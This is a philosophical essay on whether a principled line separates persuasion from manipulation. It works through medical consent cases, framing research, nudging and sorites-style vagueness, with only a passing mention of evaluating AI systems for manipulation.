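# Defending the distinction between persuasion and manipulation against the ubiquity and vagueness objections

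## Persuasion, manipulation and two objections to the line between them

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with two other ways of influencing people. Rational persuasion ("persuasion", for short) offers people reasons they can consider and assess, while coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative. *An Elusive Concept* (Shlomo Cohen, 2025) dates the psychological sense of "manipulation" in English to 1828 and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Most people who use the word mean it as a criticism, and many medical ethicists hold that a patient manipulated into agreeing has not validly consented.

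Sceptics doubt that any principled line separates manipulation from persuasion. Some argue that influence unrelated to reasons is everywhere, even in the most respectable arguments (the ubiquity objection). Others argue that the cases shade into one another without a break (the vagueness objection). The dispute has practical consequences for AI systems that influence people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can rigorously test a model for manipulation without first distinguishing it from persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links AI manipulation to harms ranging from the exploitation of individuals to the erosion of public trust. If the sceptics are right, anyone who wants to prevent these harms lacks a principled way to do so without also restricting ordinary persuasion.

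### A doctor, a patient and a drug

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor whose patient needs a drug. Robert Noggle retells the case in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). In the first version, which is a case of persuasion, the doctor explains what the drug does, how likely it is to help and what the side effects are, and the patient thinks it over and agrees.

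Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, give a stricter definition. By their conditions the doctor persuades the patient if:

1. she brings it about that he intends to take the drug,
2. she does so only by giving him reasons for it,
3. he forms the intention because he recognises at least some of those reasons, and
4. she intends all of this.

They claim only that the four conditions together are enough for persuasion, and they allow for looser kinds. The condition about recognising reasons excludes cases where someone changes her mind by accident. In their example, a man phones a friend to say that she should replace her old handset because it is insecure. The friend does not care about privacy, but while straining to hear him she notices how poor the sound is and decides to buy a new phone. The caller did not persuade her, even though he gave her reasons and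 she changed her mind.

The condition about giving reasons excludes threats and bribes. A threat does supply a reason in one sense, but the person making the threat creates that reason. A doctor who tells a patient that a drug halves the risk of a stroke points to a reason that existed before she spoke. If she says she will stop treating him unless he takes the drug, she uses her power over him to create a new reason, and if he has nowhere else to go, she coerces him. Her conduct fits Allen Wood's definition, on which someone coerced into a choice makes it "because I have no acceptable alternative" (quoted in Harrison (2015), *Manipulation*, from the collection of essays reviewed there).

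Faden, Beauchamp and King were most interested in cases between persuasion and coercion. In their example, the doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses the drug. He is not convinced that taking it is best for him, but he is intimidated, and he agrees because he wants to stay on good terms with her. He could refuse, though it would be awkward and difficult. They classify the doctor's influence as manipulation.

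Many other influences are non-rational, meaning that they do not work by giving the target a reason. The doctor's calm voice is one, and the order in which she lists the treatments is another. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, although the two figures are equivalent. Not all non-rational influence looks like manipulation. Todd (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Manipulation*, describes a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping that his companion will feel attracted to him without reflecting on why she should. Few people would say that he is manipulating her. The ubiquity objection is largely a challenge to those who deny that such influence is manipulation.

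### Clear cases and two separate questions

Some cases are clearly manipulation. Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife, then works on that suspicion until Othello is beyond reasoning with. A man gaslights his partner by making her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his. A guilt-tripper makes a friend feel far guiltier than the situation warrants for preferring her own plans. Other cases are clearly persuasion. Todd describes a charity worker who asks a woman for a donation by pointing out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Mitchell and Douglas describe a climate expert who takes a sceptic through the evidence for and against climate change, confident that its weight will be enough. The expert is not neutral, but she is still persuading, since all persuaders want to change someone's mind.

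It is much harder to say what cases of manipulation have in common. Noggle's 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions* includes a story in which B. F. Skinner's students conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Nobody lied to Skinner or pressured him. Noggle used such examples to pose two puzzles: what makes them all manipulation, and what is wrong with manipulation that involves no deception.

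In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, these have become the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Answering one does not settle the other. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to learn where the bomb is seems plainly to manipulate her, and also seems justified. Conversely, Mitchell and Douglas argue that some persuasion is pro tanto wrong, meaning impermissible unless a stronger consideration defeats the case against it.

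One could define manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder is wrongful homicide. Wood objects that moral argument ought to point to objective facts that give us reason to condemn something, and a word that already contains the condemnation cannot do this. Under this definition, we would have to decide whether the doctor had wronged her patient before we could say whether she had manipulated him.

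Still, the two answers have to fit together. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence other than persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. As Noggle points out, no influence except persuasion could then ever be morally legitimate. Few would accept this, since it would condemn even a friendly smile at the counter. This gives the sceptic an opening, because the definition and the moral claim each have some appeal on their own.

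### The ubiquity objection

Three different arguments go by this name. The purity argument exploits the word "only" in the requirement that a persuader work only by giving reasons:

1. An influence is persuasion only if it is free of non-rational influence.
2. No actual influence is free of non-rational influence.
3. So no actual influence is persuasion.
4. Any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is manipulation.
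5. So every influence short of coercion is manipulation, and the line has nothing on one side of it.

The second premise is harder to deny than it looks. The doctor can take off her white coat and read the facts from a sheet, but if she gives both the survival figure and the fatality figure, she has to give one of them first, and she has to speak in some tone of voice. Cohen traces the problem to the nature of language. The sentence "Go on, do as you said!" may be an order, a plea or a taunt, depending on the delivery, which the hearer cannot assess as he would assess a reason. If influence of that sort counts as bypassing reason, Cohen concludes, "all of language is manipulation". He intends this as a reductio of theories that define manipulation as whatever bypasses reason. But a determined sceptic will keep the definition, accept the conclusion and give up the distinction between persuasion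 and manipulation.

The inevitability argument comes from the debate over nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a set of options that steer choice without removing options or changing incentives much. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, called many objections to nudging "a literal nonstarter", because every way of presenting a choice influences the chooser somehow. Thomas Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets out the reasoning in a general form, which he goes on to test:

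1. All the influences that some intervention exerts on people's choices are of a kind that would have been present without it.
2. An intervention does not wrong people if all the influences it exerts are of a kind that would have applied to their choices anyway.
3. So the intervention does not wrong them.

In the doctor's case, the patient was always going to hear one figure before the other. If the doctor had given the order no thought, habit would have settled it and the order would have swayed him just as surely. Douglas adds that only morally relevant differences can count as differences in kind. Otherwise, a cafeteria that rearranged its shelves on a Tuesday would exert a new kind of influence merely because the staff usually do it on Wednesdays.

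In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) offer a version of the inevitability argument designed to meet the obvious reply that influence by design differs morally from influence by accident because a designer imposes her will on someone else. Their cafeteria manager, Carolyn, can predict how any layout will steer her customers, including a random one and the one that would result if she did nothing. She must choose a layout knowing its effect, so she controls the effect whichever she picks. Carolyn loses her job after a customer protests, and a skeleton staff accidentally recreates nearly the same layout. Her equally expert successor, James, sees what it will do and happily leaves it alone. They argue that the customer has exactly as much to complain about under James as under Carolyn.

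They restrict the claim to people who can reliably predict the effects of the alternatives. A novice who understands only one trick and tries it could have refrained, so the complaint against him stands. However, a doctor who has read the research on survival and fatality figures is not a novice.

This argument bears on the evaluation question. Someone could accept it and still call the doctor's choice of figure manipulative, if they added that this sort of manipulation wrongs nobody. A sceptic would be content with that, because a distinction with no bearing on whether the doctor has wronged her patient is of little use to the doctor or the patient.

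The usefulness argument begins from everyday life. Cohen narrates an ordinary morning: an alarm clock set ten minutes fast, a small daughter who hears that dressing quickly will show she is "truly a grown up", a big smile for the grouchy landlord on the stairs. Patricia Greenspan, in *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), recalls Tom Sawyer, who feigns such enthusiasm for whitewashing a fence that his friends pay to do it for him, and no harm comes of it. Closer to the doctor's surgery there is Anne Barnhill's nurse, whom Harrison mentions, who flirts with a patient to get him to take his medicine. From cases like these the sceptic argues:

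1. Manipulation runs through almost all of social life, and a great deal of it is harmless or does good.
2. So manipulation is not typically worse than other influence.
3. A distinction marks a moral difference only if what falls on one side is at least typically worse than what falls on the other.
4. So the distinction between persuasion and manipulation marks no moral difference.

Sarah Buss and Cohen both lend support to the argument. Buss holds that manipulation is often benign and even valuable, and Cohen denies that it is even typically bad. A sceptic who reasons this way can grant that persuasion exists and that people can usually recognise it. But she must count many things as manipulative, because the category looks more innocent when it includes more cases like smiles and alarm clocks set fast.

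### The vagueness objection

Picture the doctor again, on a series of visits. On the first she states the facts about the drug. On the next she states them with a grave face. Later she adds that she would take it herself, then that she would be sorry to see him refuse, then that she would be upset, and by the last visit she is letting a long silence do the work while the patient worries about losing her goodwill. The series begins with persuasion and ends with the manipulation that Faden, Beauchamp and King described. Nowhere in it do two neighbouring visits seem different enough for one to be persuasion and the next manipulation. The objection generalises:

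1. The cases between clear persuasion and clear manipulation form a continuum.
2. A continuum contains no sharp boundary.
3. A principled distinction needs a sharp boundary.
4. So there is no principled distinction between persuasion and manipulation.

Many philosophers who are not sceptics accept the opening premise. Joel Feinberg put the ways of getting people to act on a spectrum of force, with compulsion at one end, simple requests at the other, and manipulation and persuasion side by side in between. Sapir Handelman prefers a space with several dimensions, in which an influence can move gradually from persuasion towards coercion, outright lying, or greater control over the target. This probably describes the cases better, but it does not help the defender of the line, because it only adds directions in which cases can differ by degree. Cohen, who treats manipulation as a cluster concept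 (one we apply on the strength of several criteria, none of them necessary), also expects no clear boundary. But he still accepts clear cases at both ends, so he would have to reject the premise on which the objection depends, that a principled distinction needs a sharp boundary.

### What a reply has to show

"Principled line" can mean at least three things. A line is sharp if every case falls on one side or the other. It is definable if someone can state conditions that all cases of manipulation meet and no other influence does. It marks a real difference if the cases on its two sides differ in a way that explains our verdicts about the clear cases and gives us reason to treat the two sides differently.

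A line can have some of these properties without the rest. A line between the doctor's sentences of more than twelve words and those of twelve or fewer is sharp and definable but worthless. A definition can also be vague. Sunstein's working definition, which Cohen quotes, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, and reasonable people will differ over how much is sufficient. A real difference might also be impossible to define, as it would be if manipulation were a cluster concept.

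The vagueness objection challenges the sharpness of the line between persuasion and manipulation, and it concludes that there is no line only by assuming that a line must be sharp. The ubiquity arguments are more dangerous because they target the difference itself. If the purity argument succeeds, there is no persuasion for manipulation to differ from. If either of the other two succeeds, the difference may exist, but nobody needs to care about it, at least in the cases that argument covers.

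A defender of the distinction therefore has to show that some actual influence is persuasion despite its tone and word order. She has to find something beyond our disapproval of Iago that sets him apart from the charity worker, either in how he influences Othello or in why he chooses his means. That feature has to matter morally, if only as a pro tanto reason against using such means. It should also help with unfamiliar cases, since Noggle says any answer to the identification question should provide guidance, if not strict criteria.

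A defender of the distinction does not have to draw a sharp line. She does not strictly need a definition either, although most of the accounts based on hidden influence, trickery, responsiveness to reasons and transparency aim to give one. An account that misclassifies the flirting nurse or Skinner's students might fail as a definition and still answer the sceptic, provided that the feature it identifies separates the doctor who explains from the doctor who intimidates.

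## Why common non-rational influence does not make all persuasion manipulative

People constantly influence one another by means other than reasons, even while they are giving reasons. All three ubiquity arguments start from this fact, and a defender of the distinction can accept it. She can also answer the arguments without first settling what manipulation is, as long as she can point to clear cases of it.

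### Reasons with something else mixed in

The purity argument works only if every influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is manipulation. Two examples in Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry make that hard to believe. The first is an appeal to the Golden Rule. Suppose a woman wants her brother to stop reading their mother's letters aloud at parties, and asks how he would feel if someone did that with his own letters. Her question may tell him nothing new and work mainly by making him uncomfortable. Noggle doubts that all such appeals are manipulative, even those that rely more on feelings than on facts, and he says much the same of graphic warnings about smoking. The second example is dressing up for an interview. A good suit worn for one morning is poor evidence of what a candidate is like the rest of the year, but it would be odd to call him a manipulator for wearing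 it in the hope of impressing people.

The sceptic could reply that the sister did give her brother a reason, because imagining the scene showed him how their mother would feel. That is plausible, but if a vivid feeling can put someone in touch with a reason, then much of the tone and emotion in ordinary conversation no longer counts as non-rational, and it becomes less obvious that all influence has non-rational elements. Alternatively, she could insist that the sister and the candidate both manipulate. But a candidate who wears a suit would still differ from one who forges a reference, and we would still want to know how.

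Influence can be non-rational without being manipulative, and it can also be manipulative while working through the target's reasoning. Iago gets Othello to reason from a handkerchief that looks like evidence, and Othello draws the conclusion himself. A doctor who lets her patient know that she will be upset tells him something true and relevant, since he has to go on seeing her. So we cannot tell how much manipulation there is by showing that non-rational influence is everywhere.

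The remaining premise of the purity argument is its first, that persuasion must be free of non-rational influence. But persuasion can include a non-rational element as long as that element doesn't explain the change of mind. The doctor has to speak in some tone of voice, but she can still work *only* by giving reasons, as Mitchell and Douglas require, if her tone is not what changes the patient's mind.

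Suppose the patient agrees to take the drug after the doctor calmly gives him the facts about it. The facts explain his decision if he would also have agreed had she given them in a flat voice, but would have refused had she calmly told him that the drug helped one patient in a thousand and often damaged the liver. Her calm voice explains his decision if he would have refused after hearing the same facts in a flat voice, but agreed after hearing the bad facts in a calm one.

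Some cases are harder because the non-rational influence changes the decision. A frightened patient may need the calm voice before he can take anything in. Without it he would have refused the drug, but it changed his decision by letting him hear about the drug. Had the drug been a bad one, the same calm would have helped him turn it down. *Nudges in a post-truth world* reviews evidence of a similar effect on beliefs. People who are motivated to accept a false claim can come to respond appropriately to the evidence against it if they receive that evidence in certain ways, though they do not always end up with the best-supported view. The presentation is not itself a reason, but it helps people respond to reasons. Similarly, the hearer of Cohen's sentence has to know whether it is an order, a plea or a taunt before he can assess it.

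A patient who is almost evenly torn is a harder case. If the doctor's calm voice tips his decision, the reasons and the voice both explain it, and it is fair to say that the doctor partly persuaded him. Perhaps neither of them will ever know how much the voice contributed, but that doesn't make persuasion and non-rational influence the same thing, just as two diseases aren't the same because a pathologist can't tell which one killed a man. The defender only has to reject the sceptic's standard, on which any trace of non-rational influence cancels every reason the patient weighed. Even if the voice alone explained his decision, showing that the doctor manipulated him would take a further argument, since people are also charmed by voices that nobody is using to influence them.

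### What the framing study found

The inevitability argument relies on influences that psychologists have measured. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. Participants chose between surgery and radiation therapy using data on the results of both, given as cumulative probabilities and also as life expectancy. The groups differed in whether they were told which treatment was which, and in whether they read about the probability of living or of dying.

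In all three populations, surgery was substantially more attractive relative to radiation when the figures gave the probability of living. It also became more attractive when the researchers named the treatments and when they gave the information as life expectancy.

Only the first of these effects is a clear example of non-rational influence, because a survival rate and the matching death rate carry the same information. Someone who learns that one of the treatments is surgery can draw on whatever else she knows about operations. Life expectancy and cumulative probabilities are different summaries, and a person might have good reason to care more about one than the other.

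The physicians' answers count against the idea of an expert who is immune to the effect and uses it on others. A doctor may favour surgery partly because of how someone once presented the figures to her.

The study compared groups, so it shows that the wording changed how attractive surgery was overall, but it does not identify the individuals whose choice depended on the wording. Presumably some respondents would have chosen surgery either way, and for them the wording accompanied the reasons without changing the choice. A doctor who says "90% survive" cannot easily tell which kind of patient she is talking to.

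### Unavoidable influence and the crowded subway

According to the inevitability argument, the doctor may deliberately choose the survival figure because her patient was bound to hear one figure or the other first. Noggle replies with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. He takes advantage of the crush to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. Somebody was going to bump the rival anyway, but that does not excuse Jones. Similarly, the fact that accidental non-rational influences are unavoidable does not by itself make it legitimate to use such influences on purpose. Noggle notes that Massimo Renzo argues similarly in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025).

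The story refutes an inference, but it does not show that the doctor does anything wrong, because Jones harms his rival for his own gain and the doctor may be doing neither. A sceptic will also point out that Jones could have stood still, whereas the doctor has to say something. Carolyn, the cafeteria manager in Ivanković and Moles's example, is in the same position as the doctor because she has to choose some layout.

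We can change the subway story to match. Suppose the train lurches and Jones is bound to knock someone out of the door, but can choose whom. Nobody can then blame him for leaving someone on the platform. But if he picks his rival so that he can get the job himself, the rival can complain about his reason for choosing. Likewise, Carolyn's customers cannot complain that her layout steers them, but they can complain if she put the stale pastries at eye level because nobody was buying them. If her successor James keeps that layout for the same reason, they can complain about him too. Even if Ivanković and Moles are right that the two managers are on a par, that doesn't settle how much cause the customers have for complaint.

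Douglas challenges the same inference with a different cafeteria, whose staff want their customers to eat healthier food. The staff could put this food at eye level, or they could use the sprinklers to release a safe drug that gives anyone who inhales it a mild desire for the flavours that vegetables have. The spray is visible, and people generally know that some cafeterias use it, but most customers never wonder whether this one does. Many people who wouldn't mind the food's placement would say that the spray wrongs the customers.

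Yet the defence that similar influences were present anyway seems to cover both the spray and the rearranged shelves. Chemistry affects what people want for lunch on any day. The hormone angiotensin II influences how thirsty they are, and very low blood sugar makes them hungry and impatient. The spray replaces some of these chemical influences with others. The new influence is intentional and probably favours different food, but the same is true when staff rearrange the shelves. The defender of nudges has already had to say that such differences do not always matter. Critics of nudging say that they do. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Douglas quotes, hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another".

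Douglas looks for a difference that would make the spray wrong but not the shelf arrangement. The drug might be stronger than the influences it replaces, but we can imagine a dose that isn't, and nudges also vary in strength. Healthy food at eye level, for instance, may attract people more than the bottled water that staff would have put there to save restocking time. A more promising difference is that the spray acts directly on the body, and people have a right to bodily integrity. Douglas answers that this right is usually thought to rest on deeper rights over one's own person, and critics accuse nudges of infringing those same rights. Defenders of nudges tend to reply that an influence infringes no such right if people know that influences of its type are in use, they can easily avoid it, and it does not exploit any irrationality in them. The spray could meet these conditions too. The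 government could announce it, and customers could ask about it at the counter and eat elsewhere.

Douglas concludes only that if the defence works for typical nudges, it also works for some versions of the spray. People who see nothing wrong with the spray can accept this, but those who object to it must either find a relevant difference between the spray and nudges or defend nudges with something better than the fact that similar influences would have been present anyway. Douglas thinks further work on rights over the body might reveal such a difference, but he sees no reason to assume in advance that it will.

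### The best case for choosing a frame

A better defence of deliberate framing is that, because some frame will inevitably influence the patient, a doctor who knows the effects has a duty to choose the one that will help him decide well. Leaving the choice to chance would be careless. Andreas Schmidt and Neil Levy give this defence some support. According to *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (2022), Schmidt denies that nudges harness irrational processes or subvert rationality, and Levy denies that they fail to give reasons. If a patient is so terrified of surgery that he hears "10% die" and nothing after it, a doctor who tells him that 90% survive may be removing an obstacle to his thinking.

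For other patients, it is less clear what deciding well would be. One patient dreads dying during an operation, while another with the same tumour wants whatever offers the longest life. Since both figures are accurate, a doctor who chooses between them for their effect must have some view of what the patient ought to choose. Her choice may serve him if she knows what he cares about, but if she knows only what she would do in his place, she is substituting her judgment for his. Renzo would object even if her choice served the patient's own goals. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that when I manipulate you towards a goal you already have, "I am still imposing my end on you."

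The doctor also has an option that the argument leaves out. She can give both figures and point out that they describe the same outcome. One of them will still come first, but the order won't necessarily sway the patient as much as a single figure would have. McNeil and colleagues suggested that making physicians and patients aware of these effects could help reduce bias.

The doctor's motive also matters. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudging is compatible with reasoning well, and that this raises another worry, because the designers of a nudge can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. A surgeon might quote the survival figure to the terrified patient only to fill a gap in the operating list. The patient may think as clearly as he would have with a more conscientious surgeon and still have grounds for resentment.

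So the defence works for some deliberate framing, including the conscientious doctor's remark to the terrified patient, because of what the frame did for him and why she chose it. That some frame was unavoidable means only that she had to choose one. The spray still poses some difficulty for this defence, since Douglas argues that if Schmidt and Levy are right about nudges, their arguments extend to some drugs given without consent.

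### Love, tact and the presumption against manipulation

The usefulness argument relies on manipulation that people would be sorry to lose, and some of the best examples come from romance. In a 2005 article discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that cultivating romantic love often involves manipulative behaviour and may even require it. For example, a man might wait a day before answering a message so as not to seem too keen, suggest a restaurant with flattering light, and put off mentioning a hobby that could make him less attractive.

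Buss mainly argues against the view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. She argues that manipulation leaves the manipulated person with a choice, and usually depends on that person making one. She also argues that an autonomous person would have no reason to reject all manipulation.

One can dispute the first step. If a woman wants children and her suitor lets her believe that he does too, she still chooses whether to marry him. But the false belief makes her less able to get what she has autonomously decided to pursue, and it is reasonable to count that as a loss of autonomy. Buss also supports the sceptic less than she may seem to, because she accepts that people are sometimes obliged not to manipulate each other and denies only that the value of autonomy has much to do with this obligation.

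The man's tactics need not all get the same verdict. The flattering light resembles the interview suit, and most people would not call it manipulation at all. But defenders who reclassify every example they approve of are in effect defining manipulation as wrongful influence. The delayed answer looks more like manipulation, since he is managing her impression of how much he cares. It may still wrong nobody, because both of them expect such tactics, and defenders can deny that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would consent to are wrongful.

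In other cases the manipulation seems wrong but justified. Noggle imagines that Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and that Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Irving seems to have done the right thing on balance, but it also seems that he should have used another method if one would have worked.

These verdicts fit different views about how manipulation is wrong. On the pro tanto view, there is always some moral reason against it. On the prima facie view, there is a presumption against it, but if something defeats that presumption, no moral reason against it remains. One test of which view fits a case is whether the person ought to prefer an equally effective method that does not manipulate. Irving ought to prefer one, but a footballer who feints to the left has no such reason to let the goalkeeper know where she means to shoot. Marcia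 Baron defends a combined view that accounts for both cases. She holds that manipulation is presumptively wrong, that the presumption fails in settings such as games and drama, and that where it holds, the wrongness is pro tanto.

On Baron's view, we should expect many harmless cases, and they do not refute the presumption. There is likewise a presumption against touching strangers, although barbers, nurses and rush-hour passengers routinely touch them without doing wrong. The usefulness argument also assumes that a distinction matters morally only if one side is typically worse than the other. *Manipulative Actions* proposes instead that a moral term is useful partly insofar as it draws attention to moral features that people had not noticed. A woman who realises that her friend's reproaches are a guilt trip has learned something about them, even if she also meets many harmless white lies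 and winning smiles.

### Manipulation as a social lubricant

Cohen (2025), in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, goes further than Buss and rejects the presumption itself. He accepts that manipulation is often bad but denies that it is inherently bad, because it also acts as a "lubricant" of social frictions. One of his examples of manipulation is calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that the two of you can get on.

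In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), Cohen first argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because none of the features that might make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He then considers whether it might be inherently bad even if it is not wrong. He argues that manipulation enables cooperation, lowers psychological barriers and helps people understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or backfire, and concludes that something so indispensable to a good human life cannot plausibly be pro tanto bad.

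If Cohen's list of wrong-making features is complete, the first stage refutes the view that every case of manipulation is pro tanto wrong. It does not refute Baron's view, which never required a wrong-making feature in every case. The second stage threatens her view more, but there Cohen moves quickly from "indispensable" to "not bad". A surgeon's incision is indispensable but still an injury, which is why patients would rather have a pill. Cohen's best reply would be that nobody wishes for an alternative to tact in this way. Few people put at ease by a host's joke wish the host had argued them out of their shyness instead. That seems right, but it supports his conclusion only if the joke was manipulation, and someone who uses the word more narrowly will say it was not.

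Sophie Gibert, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, challenges the moral verdict in another way. She holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, so its being manipulation adds nothing. She then has to find, in every clearly wrongful case, an infringed right that we have independent reason to believe in. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the more serious issue is whether manipulation is wrong by default, and observes that Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. The footballer's feint is a similar case, and Baron's view already allows for it.

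If, however, Cohen is right that there is no presumption against manipulation, the defender has to give up the claim that manipulation as such counts against an action. She would have to appeal to Iago's deceit and malice to explain what is wrong with him. But she could still distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because Cohen's argument is about the moral status of manipulation and assumes that distinction. His claim that manipulation helps where rational persuasion fails would make no sense if the two were the same.

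Cohen's account of politics relies on the distinction even more plainly. *On Manipulation in Politics* (Cohen 2025) argues that democracies need manipulation for purposes such as mobilising people and negotiating, and sometimes for overcoming people's unwillingness to take in political information, so that rational persuasion can begin. For example, a canvasser might joke with a hostile voter until the voter is willing to listen, and then show him how the council's plans would affect his bus route. Cohen may call the joke manipulation and approve of it, but the effect on the bus route is still a reason that the voter can check.

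## What borderline cases do and do not show

Someone can accept that persuasion and manipulation both exist and still doubt that a principled line separates them, because some cases fall in between. The doctor whose visits shift gradually from explanation to intimidation gives us a series of such cases, but several things change across the visits, including her expression, her disappointment and her silences. The objection is easier to examine in a series where only one thing changes.

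### A hundred sales pitches

A salesman wants a pensioner to buy loft insulation, which he knows would save her £100 a year. There are 100 possible versions of his pitch, which differ only in the annual saving he claims. In pitch 1 he says £100, and the figure rises by £5 with each version, reaching £595 in pitch 100. He knows that she worries about her bills, and he picks each figure for its effect on her.

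Pitch 1 is persuasion. Pitch 100 looks like manipulation, and Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes exaggerating an option's advantages among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative. Anyone who would rather call pitch 100 a plain lie can ask where honest persuasion stops, and the puzzle will be the same. The sceptic argues:

1. Pitch 1 is persuasion.
2. For any number *n* from 1 to 99, if pitch *n* is persuasion, then so is pitch *n* + 1.
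3. So pitch 100 is persuasion.

Philosophers call the second step the tolerance premise, because it implies that the word "persuasion" tolerates small changes. It is hard to believe that an extra £5 could turn persuasion into manipulation, but the same reasoning works in reverse. Pitch 100 is manipulation, and if taking £5 off never turns manipulation into persuasion, then pitch 1 is manipulation too, even though the salesman told the exact truth. Together, the two arguments imply that every pitch is both persuasion and manipulation.

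This is a version of the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. His example was a heap of wheat (*soros* is Greek for "heap"), and similar arguments work for "bald", "tall" and "old". Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, discusses a version in which a man who weighs 100 pounds is thin, a thin man who gains an ounce is still thin, and so the man will still be thin after gaining 400 pounds. As Graff notes, most philosophers agree that we should not accept the tolerance premise, but giving it up does not by itself solve the paradox. We still want to know how the premise can fail when no single ounce seems to make the difference.

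Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, names three of the most popular theories, and each has an answer.

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries and that we cannot know where they lie. Perhaps pitch 37 is persuasion and pitch 38 is not. Timothy Williamson argues that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody knows all the facts about usage or how they fix the boundary. Our knowledge is also inexact. We can know that a pitch is persuasion only if the pitches next to it are persuasion too, so we could never know this about pitch 37. On this view, the tolerance premise is false. The drawback is that we have to believe in a boundary nobody could ever find, which even epistemicists admit is counterintuitive.

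Supervaluationists think our usage leaves the boundary unsettled. Suppose it would be reasonable to draw the line anywhere from just after pitch 20 to just after pitch 69. On their view, a statement is true if it would be true wherever we drew the line within that range, and false if it would be false wherever we drew it. "Pitch 5 is persuasion" is then true, "pitch 90 is persuasion" is false, and "pitch 45 is persuasion" is neither. Wherever we draw the line, some pitch is the last one that counts as persuasion, so the tolerance premise is false. But which pitch is last depends on where we draw the line, so we can't truly say of any particular £5 that it made the difference. Critics find it odd that some pitch could be the last without any particular pitch being the last.

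Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true. Suppose "this is persuasion" is completely true of the first 20 pitches, becomes 0.02 less true with each pitch after that, and is completely false from pitch 70 onwards. Under the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's rule, an "if … then" statement falls short of complete truth by exactly as much as its second part is less true than its first. Each step between pitch 20 and pitch 70 is therefore 0.98 true, which is why each one sounds right, but the 50 losses of 0.02 add up to 1. The tolerance premise is nearly true, yet relying on it repeatedly takes us from a truth to a falsehood. Critics ask what could make a statement 0.62 true rather than 0.6.

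The vagueness objection depends on two assumptions, that a continuum contains no sharp boundary and that a principled distinction needs one. Epistemicists reject the first, while supervaluationists and degree theorists reject the second. All three agree that pitch 1 is persuasion and pitch 100 is not, so a defender of the distinction does not have to choose between them.

The sceptic could reject all three theories and conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing. That position is consistent, but it also implies that there are no heaps or bald men, so she would no longer have an objection specific to manipulation.

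She might instead ask where the clear cases end. A sharp line between clear cases of persuasion and borderline ones is no easier to believe in than one between persuasion and manipulation. This is a serious problem for supervaluationists and degree theorists. But the defender only needs pitch 1 and pitch 100 to be clear cases, and we can be sure that they are without knowing whether pitch 20 is.

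An example in Dougherty's *Vague Value* (2013) suggests that moral distinctions need not be more precise than words like "heap". You may rescue a friend instead of a small group of strangers, but not instead of a very large group, and no particular size seems to mark the limit. It would be strange to conclude that the number of strangers does not matter. Similarly, it may be slightly wrong to exaggerate the pensioner's savings by £5 and much worse to exaggerate them by £300. If the wrong grows with the exaggeration, little of moral importance depends on which pitch is the first to count as "manipulation".

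Borderline cases do show that some questions have no answer we could discover. Anyone who is certain about pitch 45 is claiming to know something that nobody knows, and an authority that needs a verdict has to stipulate one. A regulator might let salesmen overstate savings by up to 10%, which would allow pitch 3 and forbid pitch 4. The 10% figure isn't special, but there are good reasons to have some limit, and any limit that allows pitch 1 and forbids pitch 100 reflects the difference between them.

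### When several features combine

In the pitch series, we know which feature matters and are unsure only how much of it is too much. In 1995, Felicia Ackerman described another kind of uncertainty, which she called "combinatorial vagueness". She connected manipulation with features including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, playing on non-rational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation. In her view, none of these is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. We might therefore know exactly how deceptive, shrewd and forceful someone was and still not know whether the combination amounted to manipulation.

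Manipulation does not always require deceiving people about one's aims, since a guilt-tripper can be open about what he wants. Deception is also not enough to make an act manipulative. Cohen describes a man, Smith, who lies to a passer-by simply to get rid of him. Smith has no interest in how the passer-by's mind works and no plan in which he plays a part. Cohen argues that this attitude is almost the opposite of a manipulator's.

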